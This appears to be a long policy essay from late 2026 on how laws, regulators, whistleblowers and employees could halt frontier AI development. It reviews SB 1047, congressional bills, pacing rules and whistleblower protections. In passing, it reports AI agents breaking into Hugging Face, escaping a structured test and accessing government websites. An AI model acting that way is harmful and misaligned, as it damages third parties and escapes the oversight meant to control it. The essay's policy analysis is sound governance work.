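A red line prohibits something outright, whatever a company's own framework allows. California nearly adopted one in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and later violations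 could bring larger penalties.

A company about to cross that line would have had a real duty to stop, because it could not have used the model without showing that its safeguards made the risk reasonable. Myrow reports in *California could be the first state to require standards* that the computer scientist Andrew Ng objected during the debate that developers of a general-purpose technology could not know what the law required of them. Elon Musk supported the bill, and Representative Nancy Pelosi of San Francisco opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing in part that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

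Ng's objection has some force. Courts routinely judge doctors and drivers by vague standards such as "reasonable care", but they can compare the defendant with thousands of others. A court judging a frontier developer could compare it with only a handful of companies, and the evidence about its model might well lie in Karnofsky's grey zone. This is a reason to have a regulator publish detailed rules and update them, but it does not show that the developer should decide.

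In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that no AI should cross, with strong enforcement. They suggested examples, such as keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons and banning systems that can copy themselves without human control, but left the choice of limits to governments. In early December 2026 the deadline was weeks away. The United States has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but it does not prohibit anything.

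A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The pause is the bill's most enforceable part, because officials can see whether a large training run is under way. The ban is harder to apply. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that the sponsors define superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or one capable enough to dominate humans. Models already beat people at many tasks and fail at others, so a regulator would need to know how many tasks count before the model existed.

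A ban on a practice avoids part of this difficulty. Amodei wants the law to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. An inspector can check who approves experiments and writes the code without having to predict what the finished model could do. But human involvement comes in degrees, and a company could claim to comply by having one engineer approve everything with little scrutiny. The law would have to specify what the humans must understand and be able to refuse.

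### Liability and consumer protection

Liability gives a company a reason to be cautious, but it does not set a stopping point. A court would not act against a developer about to cross a capability threshold until someone had been harmed and sued.

Amodei therefore wants regulation as well as liability. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that companies should remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every AI regulation. Under the alternative, a "safe harbor", compliance would protect a company from lawsuits, so a company that knew its regulator had missed a danger would have less reason to mention it.

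Liability can be useful for accidents of ordinary size. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they harmed a company that had not agreed to take part in the test. A rule that made developers pay for such break-ins, even without proof of carelessness, would give them a direct reason to strengthen their test environments. But a company that expects to pay $50 million for an accident might well accept that cost to finish first.

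Consumer protection law can apply before anyone gets hurt, because it covers deception. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations, and had reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An investigation does not mean that either company did anything wrong.

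The FTC can impose large penalties, but usually not for a first offense. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue, for breaking a privacy order it had accepted in 2012. The same share of Anthropic's current annualized revenue would be about $7.3 billion. A developer that misled the public about its safeguards would more likely receive an order to stop first, as Facebook did in 2012.

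The FTC can punish a company for acting contrary to its public claims, but the company can avoid this by keeping its promises or by making vaguer ones. Anthropic reduced its risk of a deception case when it replaced a promise to pause with a set of public goals, whether or not that was a motive. Consumer protection law therefore works better for checking false claims about safety than for making companies stop.

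### The proposals before Congress

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Amodei's five principles, published on November 30, are only an outline for a bill. They cover risk assessments, independent tests, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and safety thresholds a company must meet before advancing further.

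| | Who tests | What needs clearance | Limit on speed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** (Trahan) | Independent organizations | Nothing in advance, but the government can block a dangerous model | None, but audits and disclosure for self-improvement | Introduced in July, now under revision |
| **MONITOR Act** (Schiff) | Independent organizations | Release of an advanced model | None | Introduced December 3 |
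| **SAFE AI Act** (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies | Internal use and release | The regulator may set one | Discussion draft |
| **Amodei's principles** | Independent testers and embedded evaluators | Further advances, under safety thresholds | A wait of 60 to 90 days between a new model and its use in building the next | Outline |

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a company about to cross a dangerous threshold could continue until officials found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The commerce secretary could then suspend or restrict its development, according to WLRN. This power is strong, but it may become available too late, because while it is unclear whether a model is dangerous, no official could show that a catastrophe was likely, let alone imminent. The bill's original text, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, defines catastrophic risk using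 the same thresholds as California's law, 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The MONITOR Act reverses the burden of proof, so a developer could not release a model if the government was unsure whether it was safe. This would keep such models from customers, but it would also delay some harmless ones. The Act does less to restrict how the developer itself uses the model in the meantime.

The SAFE AI Act also covers that period, because government evaluators would test a model before the company's own staff could use it. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three bills and the first to deal directly with pacing. CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they use for development. It could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. The bill would make developers liable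 for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would presumably cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

The bill's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency stop orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. The full-speed race in Gan's model also takes 18 months, so by that estimate the speed limit would take effect as the race ended.

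Amodei's waiting period would limit the pace of self-improvement. A company could go through at most four generations of models a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait, however fast the models worked. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). People could use the wait to study a model before it helped build the next one.

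The ceiling would not slow a company that takes five months over each generation, since its staff could keep using the previous model while they waited for permission to use the new one. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, similarly says that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today", according to Common Dreams. The waiting period is best understood as protection against sudden acceleration. Keeping capability in step with safety research would depend on Amodei's fifth principle, the safety thresholds, and he has not yet said where they should be.

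The wait also needs a rule about which models it covers. If it applied only to a model that clearly advanced the frontier, a company could avoid it by taking many steps, each too small to trigger the wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a full wait.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that approving models one by one can work. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies might continue as before "with a stamp of approval". This is a serious problem for every proposal in the table, but less so for speed limits and waiting periods than for tests, because an agency can enforce a 90-day wait without knowing how dangerous the model is.

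Others distrust the regulator more than the companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, says that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control it. In the June halt, officials used their power without published standards or a deadline. That gives his criticism some support, but it also suggests that rejecting a statute would not leave officials without power. A statute could require published standards and a deadline, and provide a right of appeal.

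Amodei backed the proposal with restraint at his own company. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, and will extend the delay if the work is not good enough by then. It has also paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. No incident caused the pretraining delay, so it is a better example of stopping in advance than the summer's pauses, which followed break-ins. But Anthropic chose the length itself and did not tie the delay to a capability threshold.

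### Lobbying and the gap between essays and bills

Until the November essay, the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted was its own draft, according to Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. The company pitched it privately to lawmakers in October. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of a disaster with over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or with losses above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, as Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported.

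Even then, the Commerce Department would be the only agency able to suspend the model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge. In June the department acted against Anthropic's models without asking a judge. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no AI incident disclosed so far has come near the level of damage the draft requires. So the summer's break-ins would not have qualified unless an official could show that something far worse was about to happen.

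Bullock grew more critical of Anthropic over six weeks. In October he called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. At the end of November he praised Amodei's essay but wrote that Anthropic's lobbying was consistent with wanting to race with as little democratic oversight as possible. This harsher verdict is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's early support for SB 53, but he is right that the October draft omits almost everything the essay asks for, including a speed limit. Amodei has promised to make passing his principles into law one of his top priorities. If Anthropic lobbies for the SAFE AI Act or something equally strict, that will be good evidence he meant it.

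Other companies have fought regulation more openly. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. These sums are large for a congressional race, but Anthropic earns $100 million in about 11 hours.

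Trade groups make an economic case for a single national rulebook. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, estimates that one would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate concerns all state AI laws, of which legislatures passed 131 in 2025, so it is little help in judging the cost of a few rules for the largest developers.

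### Votes and state laws

Congress has moved slowly. By mid-September 2026, none of the 11 AI bills that a House committee approved in July had reached a vote of the full House. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wrote the package with Lori Trahan, called the process "frustratingly slow". The safety provisions moved faster by congressional standards, going from a discussion draft to a formal bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, but a frontier developer can release a new model in that time.

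*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which means about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans if every Democrat voted in favor. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer so far, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

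A veto is a real possibility. Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and he prefers companies to police themselves. On December 3 his officials met the signers of the White House Accord, who agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have board committees review their compliance by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But within a few months after Mythos was announced, his administration went from opposing nearly all AI regulation to vetting individual models, so its position could change again after another incident.

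The only American statutes on frontier AI safety are state laws, and the federal government has tried to block them. Federal law can override state law, a power called pre-emption, but in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center has argued, but federal pressure can still work. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate that a frontier AI bill was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a state House committee without opposition but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

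A useful federal bill can also reduce safety overall if it pre-empts state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Trahan has since promised a federal "floor", which would displace only weaker state laws. None of the three current proposals would override stronger ones. Amodei takes the same position in his essay, although Anthropic's October draft did not.

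A federal floor could still lead to some lawsuits. If a state required an audit every six months by an auditor of its choice, and federal law required a yearly audit by a stricter auditor, a court would have to decide which was more protective. Such disputes seem a small drawback compared with the benefit of letting California or New York act when Congress cannot.

### Models that never reach the public

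Most of these laws and bills apply mainly when a company sells or releases a model. A developer can keep its best model to itself, use it to build a successor, and still comply.

SB 53 goes slightly further by requiring a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessments it makes of that risk. California officials may therefore learn that a company considers its unreleased model dangerous, but they have no power to make the company stop using it.

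The AI Kill Switch Act shows that a law can miss the case that inspired it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, and a company that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, or about two hours of Anthropic's revenue. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents used an unreleased model and escaped during a structured test, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

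The SAFE AI Act would close much of this gap by requiring tests before internal use, but it might not have prevented the July escape, because the test itself went wrong. To prevent such accidents, a law would need to set standards for the environments in which companies train and test their models, and those standards would have to apply while a model was still in training. Amodei's first principle is a step toward this because it calls for a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model. The assessment would bind a company only if an official could read it and refuse permission to begin training.

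## What employees and whistleblowers can do

When a company uses a dangerous model only internally, its employees may be the only people who know about the danger. For an employee's warning to stop the work, five things have to happen:

1. The employee sees the problem.
2. The employee recognizes it as a breach of a law or a company rule, or as a danger serious enough to report anyway.
3. The employee is free to report it.
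4. The report reaches someone with the power to stop the work.
5. That person or body acts in time.

If each of these happened 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, a warning would succeed only about a third of the time.

In 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. This was months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say OpenAI added no safeguards. A spokesperson told the newspaper that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

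These employees understood the problem and warned people who could have fixed it, but the warning failed because those people put the release date first.

### Who is in a position to notice

The staff who train and test a model usually learn of a problem before anyone else, but they can miss problems too. Nobody at Anthropic noticed the gap in its screening programs for eleven months.

Employees may notice fewer problems as AI does more of the work. Axios reported that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code by June 2026. Suppose ten people see that a safeguard is missing, and each has a 20 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 89 percent. If AI does most of the work and only two people see the problem, the chance falls to 36 percent.

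Secrecy has a similar effect. A company that restricts a project to a small team, to protect it from spies and rivals, also reduces the number of people who could object to it.

### When the danger is legal

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts. But training a model that might escape its developer's control is mostly legal, so an employee who warns about it may have no protection. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out that American federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. Employees of private companies have no such general protection. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who told the government about the risk of an escape before it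 happened.

California's SB 53 narrows this gap by letting employees report a large developer that violates its own safety framework, for instance by training past a threshold at which it promised to pause. If the company promised only to publish an explanation, employees have no violation to report once it has done so. A company that weakens its framework therefore also reduces what its employees can report.

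Jacob Coxon's resignation shows how little a worried employee may have to report. Coxon trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he left in September 2026. In a post announcing his departure, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. But he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that pressure to race would lead it to skip steps later. According to TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, no single discovery made him leave. He had concluded that AI development was speeding up and not under control. That may be a very good reason to want a slowdown, but it isn't a violation that an official could investigate.

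### The price of speaking

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues write that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused in 2024, putting nearly $2 million at risk. Journalists reported the terms that May. Their coverage, with little help from the law, led OpenAI to say it would not take back anyone's vested shares, drop the promise from its exit papers, and release most former employees from it.

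In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked them not to punish employees who went public after other routes had failed. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

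A company can also silence people without using a contract. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to those concerns and gave another reason, which she disputes. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is itself a warning to everyone still at the company.

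Shares that vest over time add to the pressure. An employee with $3 million in unvested shares would lose them by resigning, even if free to criticize the company afterward. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from a rise in Anthropic's valuation, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

Some employees also stay quiet because they think their employer is the most careful developer, and they fear that a public warning could drive away its customers and let a more reckless company take the lead. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. This fear is probably strongest at the companies whose staff worry most about safety.

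### Who the laws protect, and for what

The main protections differ in whom they cover and in whether a danger has to be illegal.

| Law | Who can report | What they can report | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's general labor law** | Any employee | Violations of law, including SB 53 | Lawsuit, court orders, and a fine of up to $10,000 |
| **SB 53's additional protection** | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers, even if lawful, and violations of SB 53 | The same |
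| **AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill)** | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and failures to respond to a serious danger | Complaint to the Labor Department, then a lawsuit; reinstatement and double back pay |
| **EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive** | Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers | Violations of the AI Act | Compensation and temporary court protection under national law |

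Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a protected employee can report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. At least once a quarter, they must tell their officers and directors about reports, except anyone accused in the report.

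SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. That rule would help in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's safety executive, but only if the law covered the original complaint. A concern about child safety would not count as a catastrophic danger under the law.

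Many other warnings wouldn't qualify either. The danger must reach SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It must also come from a weapon of mass destruction, from a model that carries out an attack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or from a model that escapes control. An employee who had predicted the July break-ins exactly might not have been protected, because the damage was far below $1 billion. An employee who foresaw people using a model for a huge cyberattack might not be protected either, because a human would be directing it.

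It is also unclear who counts as "responsible" for the risk of critical safety incidents under SB 53. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says the term could cover anyone who works on information security or only a small part of the safety team. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, although AI companies often hire contractors to test their models for dangerous behavior. SB 53 also doesn't explicitly protect someone who goes to the press, as some tobacco industry insiders did. The state's maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000. Anthropic earns that much in about four seconds, so a lawsuit by the employee is the only serious deterrent.

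Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fix several of these problems. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover dangers that break no law, without California's high threshold. It would also stop companies from making employees sign away their rights, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an unofficial summary. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes.

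In late September Grassley tried to get the original bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Anthropic's draft bill also includes whistleblower protections, so there seems to be less opposition to them than to a limit on the speed of AI development.

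The European AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under the AI Act, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. Insiders can send documents and answer follow-up questions without giving their names, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Legal protection against retaliation began only on August 2, 2026, so anyone who used the channel before then relied mainly on anonymity. An engineer in San Francisco can also use the channel, but may find European employment rights hard to enforce against an American employer.

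LawAI notes that New York's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and reports of danger to the public. In September 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, as Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* describes. Two months later she set up a unit to enforce the law against AI companies, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026). Her invitation is useful because employees are more likely to risk reporting if an official with investigators seems ready to act.

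### From a report to a decision

Whistleblower protections do not stop the danger an employee reports. Under SB 53, a judge can quickly order a company to reinstate an employee while the case continues, but the company could keep running the model under that order. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear power to intervene if the company has not broken a law. The state's emergency office, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change their behavior either.

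The European Commission can restrict a model only on the European market, so it could do little about one that a company uses only in California.

A report may come too late even when its recipient has enough power to act. If an employee uses the anonymous channel just after a quarterly briefing, the directors may not hear about the report for three months. In that time, a frontier developer can train a model and start using it to develop the next one. The board might act sooner if someone passed on an urgent report immediately, but the law does not require that.

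On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and at least 80 other incidents involving its agents, according to *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026). Bonta wrote that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", as The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* reported. Employees' emails could be valuable evidence in such a case. But the suit came almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the escape, and even longer after the two employees warned their executives. A court may punish the company or make it change its tests, but Bonta sued too late to prevent these break-ins.

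### What letters and resignations have changed

Employees can also act together in public, which doesn't require anyone to prove a violation. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 petition, had 1,134 signatures when it appeared, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signers wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that became necessary, as Nolan explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They did not threaten to strike or ask for an immediate pause.

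The petition was also an unusual employee protest because the employers supported it. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Their support made the petition more influential in Washington, but also makes it weak evidence that staff can push a company further than its leaders want to go.

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training that summer partly because their staff were concerned, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. But Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI's pause, and OpenAI would have had good reason to pause after its agents' attack even without a petition. On August 28, a month after Pachocki signed the petition, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

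Coxon's resignation post reached far more people, with more than 115 million views within days. Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly supported him while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that concern was greater among more senior employees. Lawmakers called for new AI rules, including some who rarely speak forcefully in debates about AI, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Democrats led the calls, joined by a smaller number of Republicans, including Senator Ted Cruz, who said he was working on a bill.

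Within a week, Amodei called for pacing and promised to admit embedded evaluators. On September 25 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes these events in sequence, but the order does not show that Coxon caused them. A more direct explanation for OpenAI's pause is the news, emerging at the same time, that its agents had accessed government websites. Amodei's plan to give outsiders employee-like access probably took longer than a week to prepare, although the attention may have affected when he published it and how quickly his rivals endorsed it.

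Coxon had less visible effect on the law. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that same month. His resignation probably made it easier for politicians and executives to support a slowdown, but there is no good evidence that it stopped a model.

### Whether scarce talent gives staff leverage

AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, so those researchers should be hard to ignore. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. This is very strong evidence that employees can change a company's most important decisions when nearly all of them agree. But OpenAI's employees used their power to overrule the board, which was supposed to be able to restrain the company. Many of them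 also stood to gain from a share sale that Altman's removal had put in doubt.

Google's employees had used similar pressure for restraint in 2018. Thousands protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, which was tiny compared with its revenue. In 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed another letter, urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. Both companies were negotiating at the time to take over an arrangement that Anthropic had refused, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

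These cases suggest that employees have leverage when many act together and their demand would cost the company little or make the employees richer. Stopping a frontier model would be expensive and would lower the value of employees' shares. Nobody has yet tried to stop a model this way, but a credible threat by most of a company's key researchers might still work, because the company could not easily continue without them.

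The opposing claim is that people who leave over safety are replaced by people who worry less, so each departure makes the company more reckless. This is plausible and fits Coxon's account that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but felt locked into the race. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over safety, and others who shared their concerns may have followed. But OpenAI has not lost everyone who worries. Leo Gao, a current researcher there, compared an uncontrolled acceleration of AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" when he signed the July petition. Without data on who replaced those who left, it is hard to say how large the effect is.

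Who replaces a departing employee matters most for internal warnings. In the earlier example, there was an 89 percent chance that at least one of the ten people who saw a missing safeguard would report it. If five of them left and their replacements would never report anything, the chance would fall to 67 percent. Resigning quietly can therefore make the company less safe.

A public resignation might make up for that loss. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, and he would probably have had less influence on the public debate if he had stayed at OpenAI and kept quiet. Former employees can criticize freely, but they soon stop knowing what the newest models can do. It is probably best for safety if some employees leave and speak publicly while others stay and report concerns.

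Employees may lose influence as AI takes over more research. A company that needs fewer researchers can replace them more easily, and those who remain will see less of the work. If employees have the power to insist on a stopping point, they probably have more of it now than they will in a few years.

### What would show that a report had stopped a model

Convincing evidence that an employee or whistleblower had caused a halt would start with a dated report about a specific danger, made before any public incident that could explain the halt. The company or a regulator would then have to stop a particular training run, release or internal use. Records or testimony would also have to show that the decision-makers relied on the report and would otherwise have gone ahead. An embedded evaluator could confirm that the work had stopped.

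No public case meets this standard, but successful warnings are harder to see than failed ones. If OpenAI's executives had listened to the two employees and tightened monitoring, the escape that journalists investigated might not have happened. Companies may have quietly fixed other problems because somebody spoke up.

From January 1, 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly report with anonymized totals about the employee reports the office has reviewed. A count of these reports would show only whether people use the channel. The yearly report would be much more useful if it included how many employee reports led a company to delay or halt its work, and how many days that took.

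## The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

Whistleblowers and lawsuits eventually restrained the rich and powerful American tobacco industry. They helped force cigarette makers to pay more than $200 billion and change their advertising, 45 years after a company chemist had reported on the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. Critics often cite this history and that of the oil companies to predict how AI developers will behave.

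### What people infer from the comparison

In a November 2025 interview on *60 Minutes*, Amodei warned that AI companies could end up like cigarette and opioid makers, which knew about dangers and did not talk about them. He concludes that AI companies must speak openly. In September 2026 he said that much of the AI industry had lied about the risks for a long time but that Anthropic never had, according to Diário de Notícias' *Líder da Anthropic acusa rivais de mentir sobre riscos da IA*.

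*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies paid for biased research, then argued that nobody knew enough to act. The paper prints three unlabeled quotations that ask for better evidence before regulation, and they are hard to tell apart: a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action and a 2024 letter by members of Congress about California's AI bill. The similarity doesn't show that the letter was wrong, since asking for more evidence is reasonable when evidence really is missing. Casper and colleagues make the more modest recommendation to start with laws that produce evidence.

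Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compares how the tobacco and technology industries paid for academic research as public opinion turned against them and legislation became more likely. Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, recommended the paper to a journalist, according to Jacobin's *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco's Playbook* (2023). The comparison is a good reason to check who funds research on AI risk, but it is little evidence of whether a company would stop short of dangerous capability.

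In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagined ExxonMobil promising in 2023 to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat, while pumping oil as usual until then. He thought OpenAI's promises to be careful later had the same flaw. He said OpenAI's best reply was that every bit of warming does harm, whereas AI may be harmless until it reaches some level of capability, but he argued that even harmless models bring that level closer. Forecasters on the site Metaculus had moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031 in about a year, which left safety researchers eight years to prepare instead of twenty.

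The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks the companies' intentions hardly matter. He described the fossil fuel industry as a machine with human parts and one fixed objective, profit, and said it had "outwitted the rest of the human race" (NZ Herald). In Fortune (2026), he said he believed the heads of the main AI companies all wanted to "disarm", but that investors would remove any who did so alone.

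These claims need different evidence. The histories of tobacco and fossil fuels can show whether companies hid what they knew, whether public knowledge was enough to restrain them, and what finally restrained them.

### What the cigarette companies knew and promised

In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 men who had other diseases. Only 2 of the men with lung cancer were nonsmokers, against 27 of the others. In 1953 an American team painted cigarette tar on the backs of mice, and 44 percent of them developed cancer. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had surveyed the research for his employer that February and concluded that it tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer.

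In December 1953 the heads of the largest cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They decided to ask for more evidence instead of attacking the findings, as Kayser-Bril (2026) recounts in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. On January 4, 1954, they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said they believed their products were "not injurious to health", but promised to fund research and to put people's health above every other consideration. In March George Weissman, a vice president of Philip Morris, said that if the company had any knowledge that it was selling something harmful, "we would stop business tomorrow".

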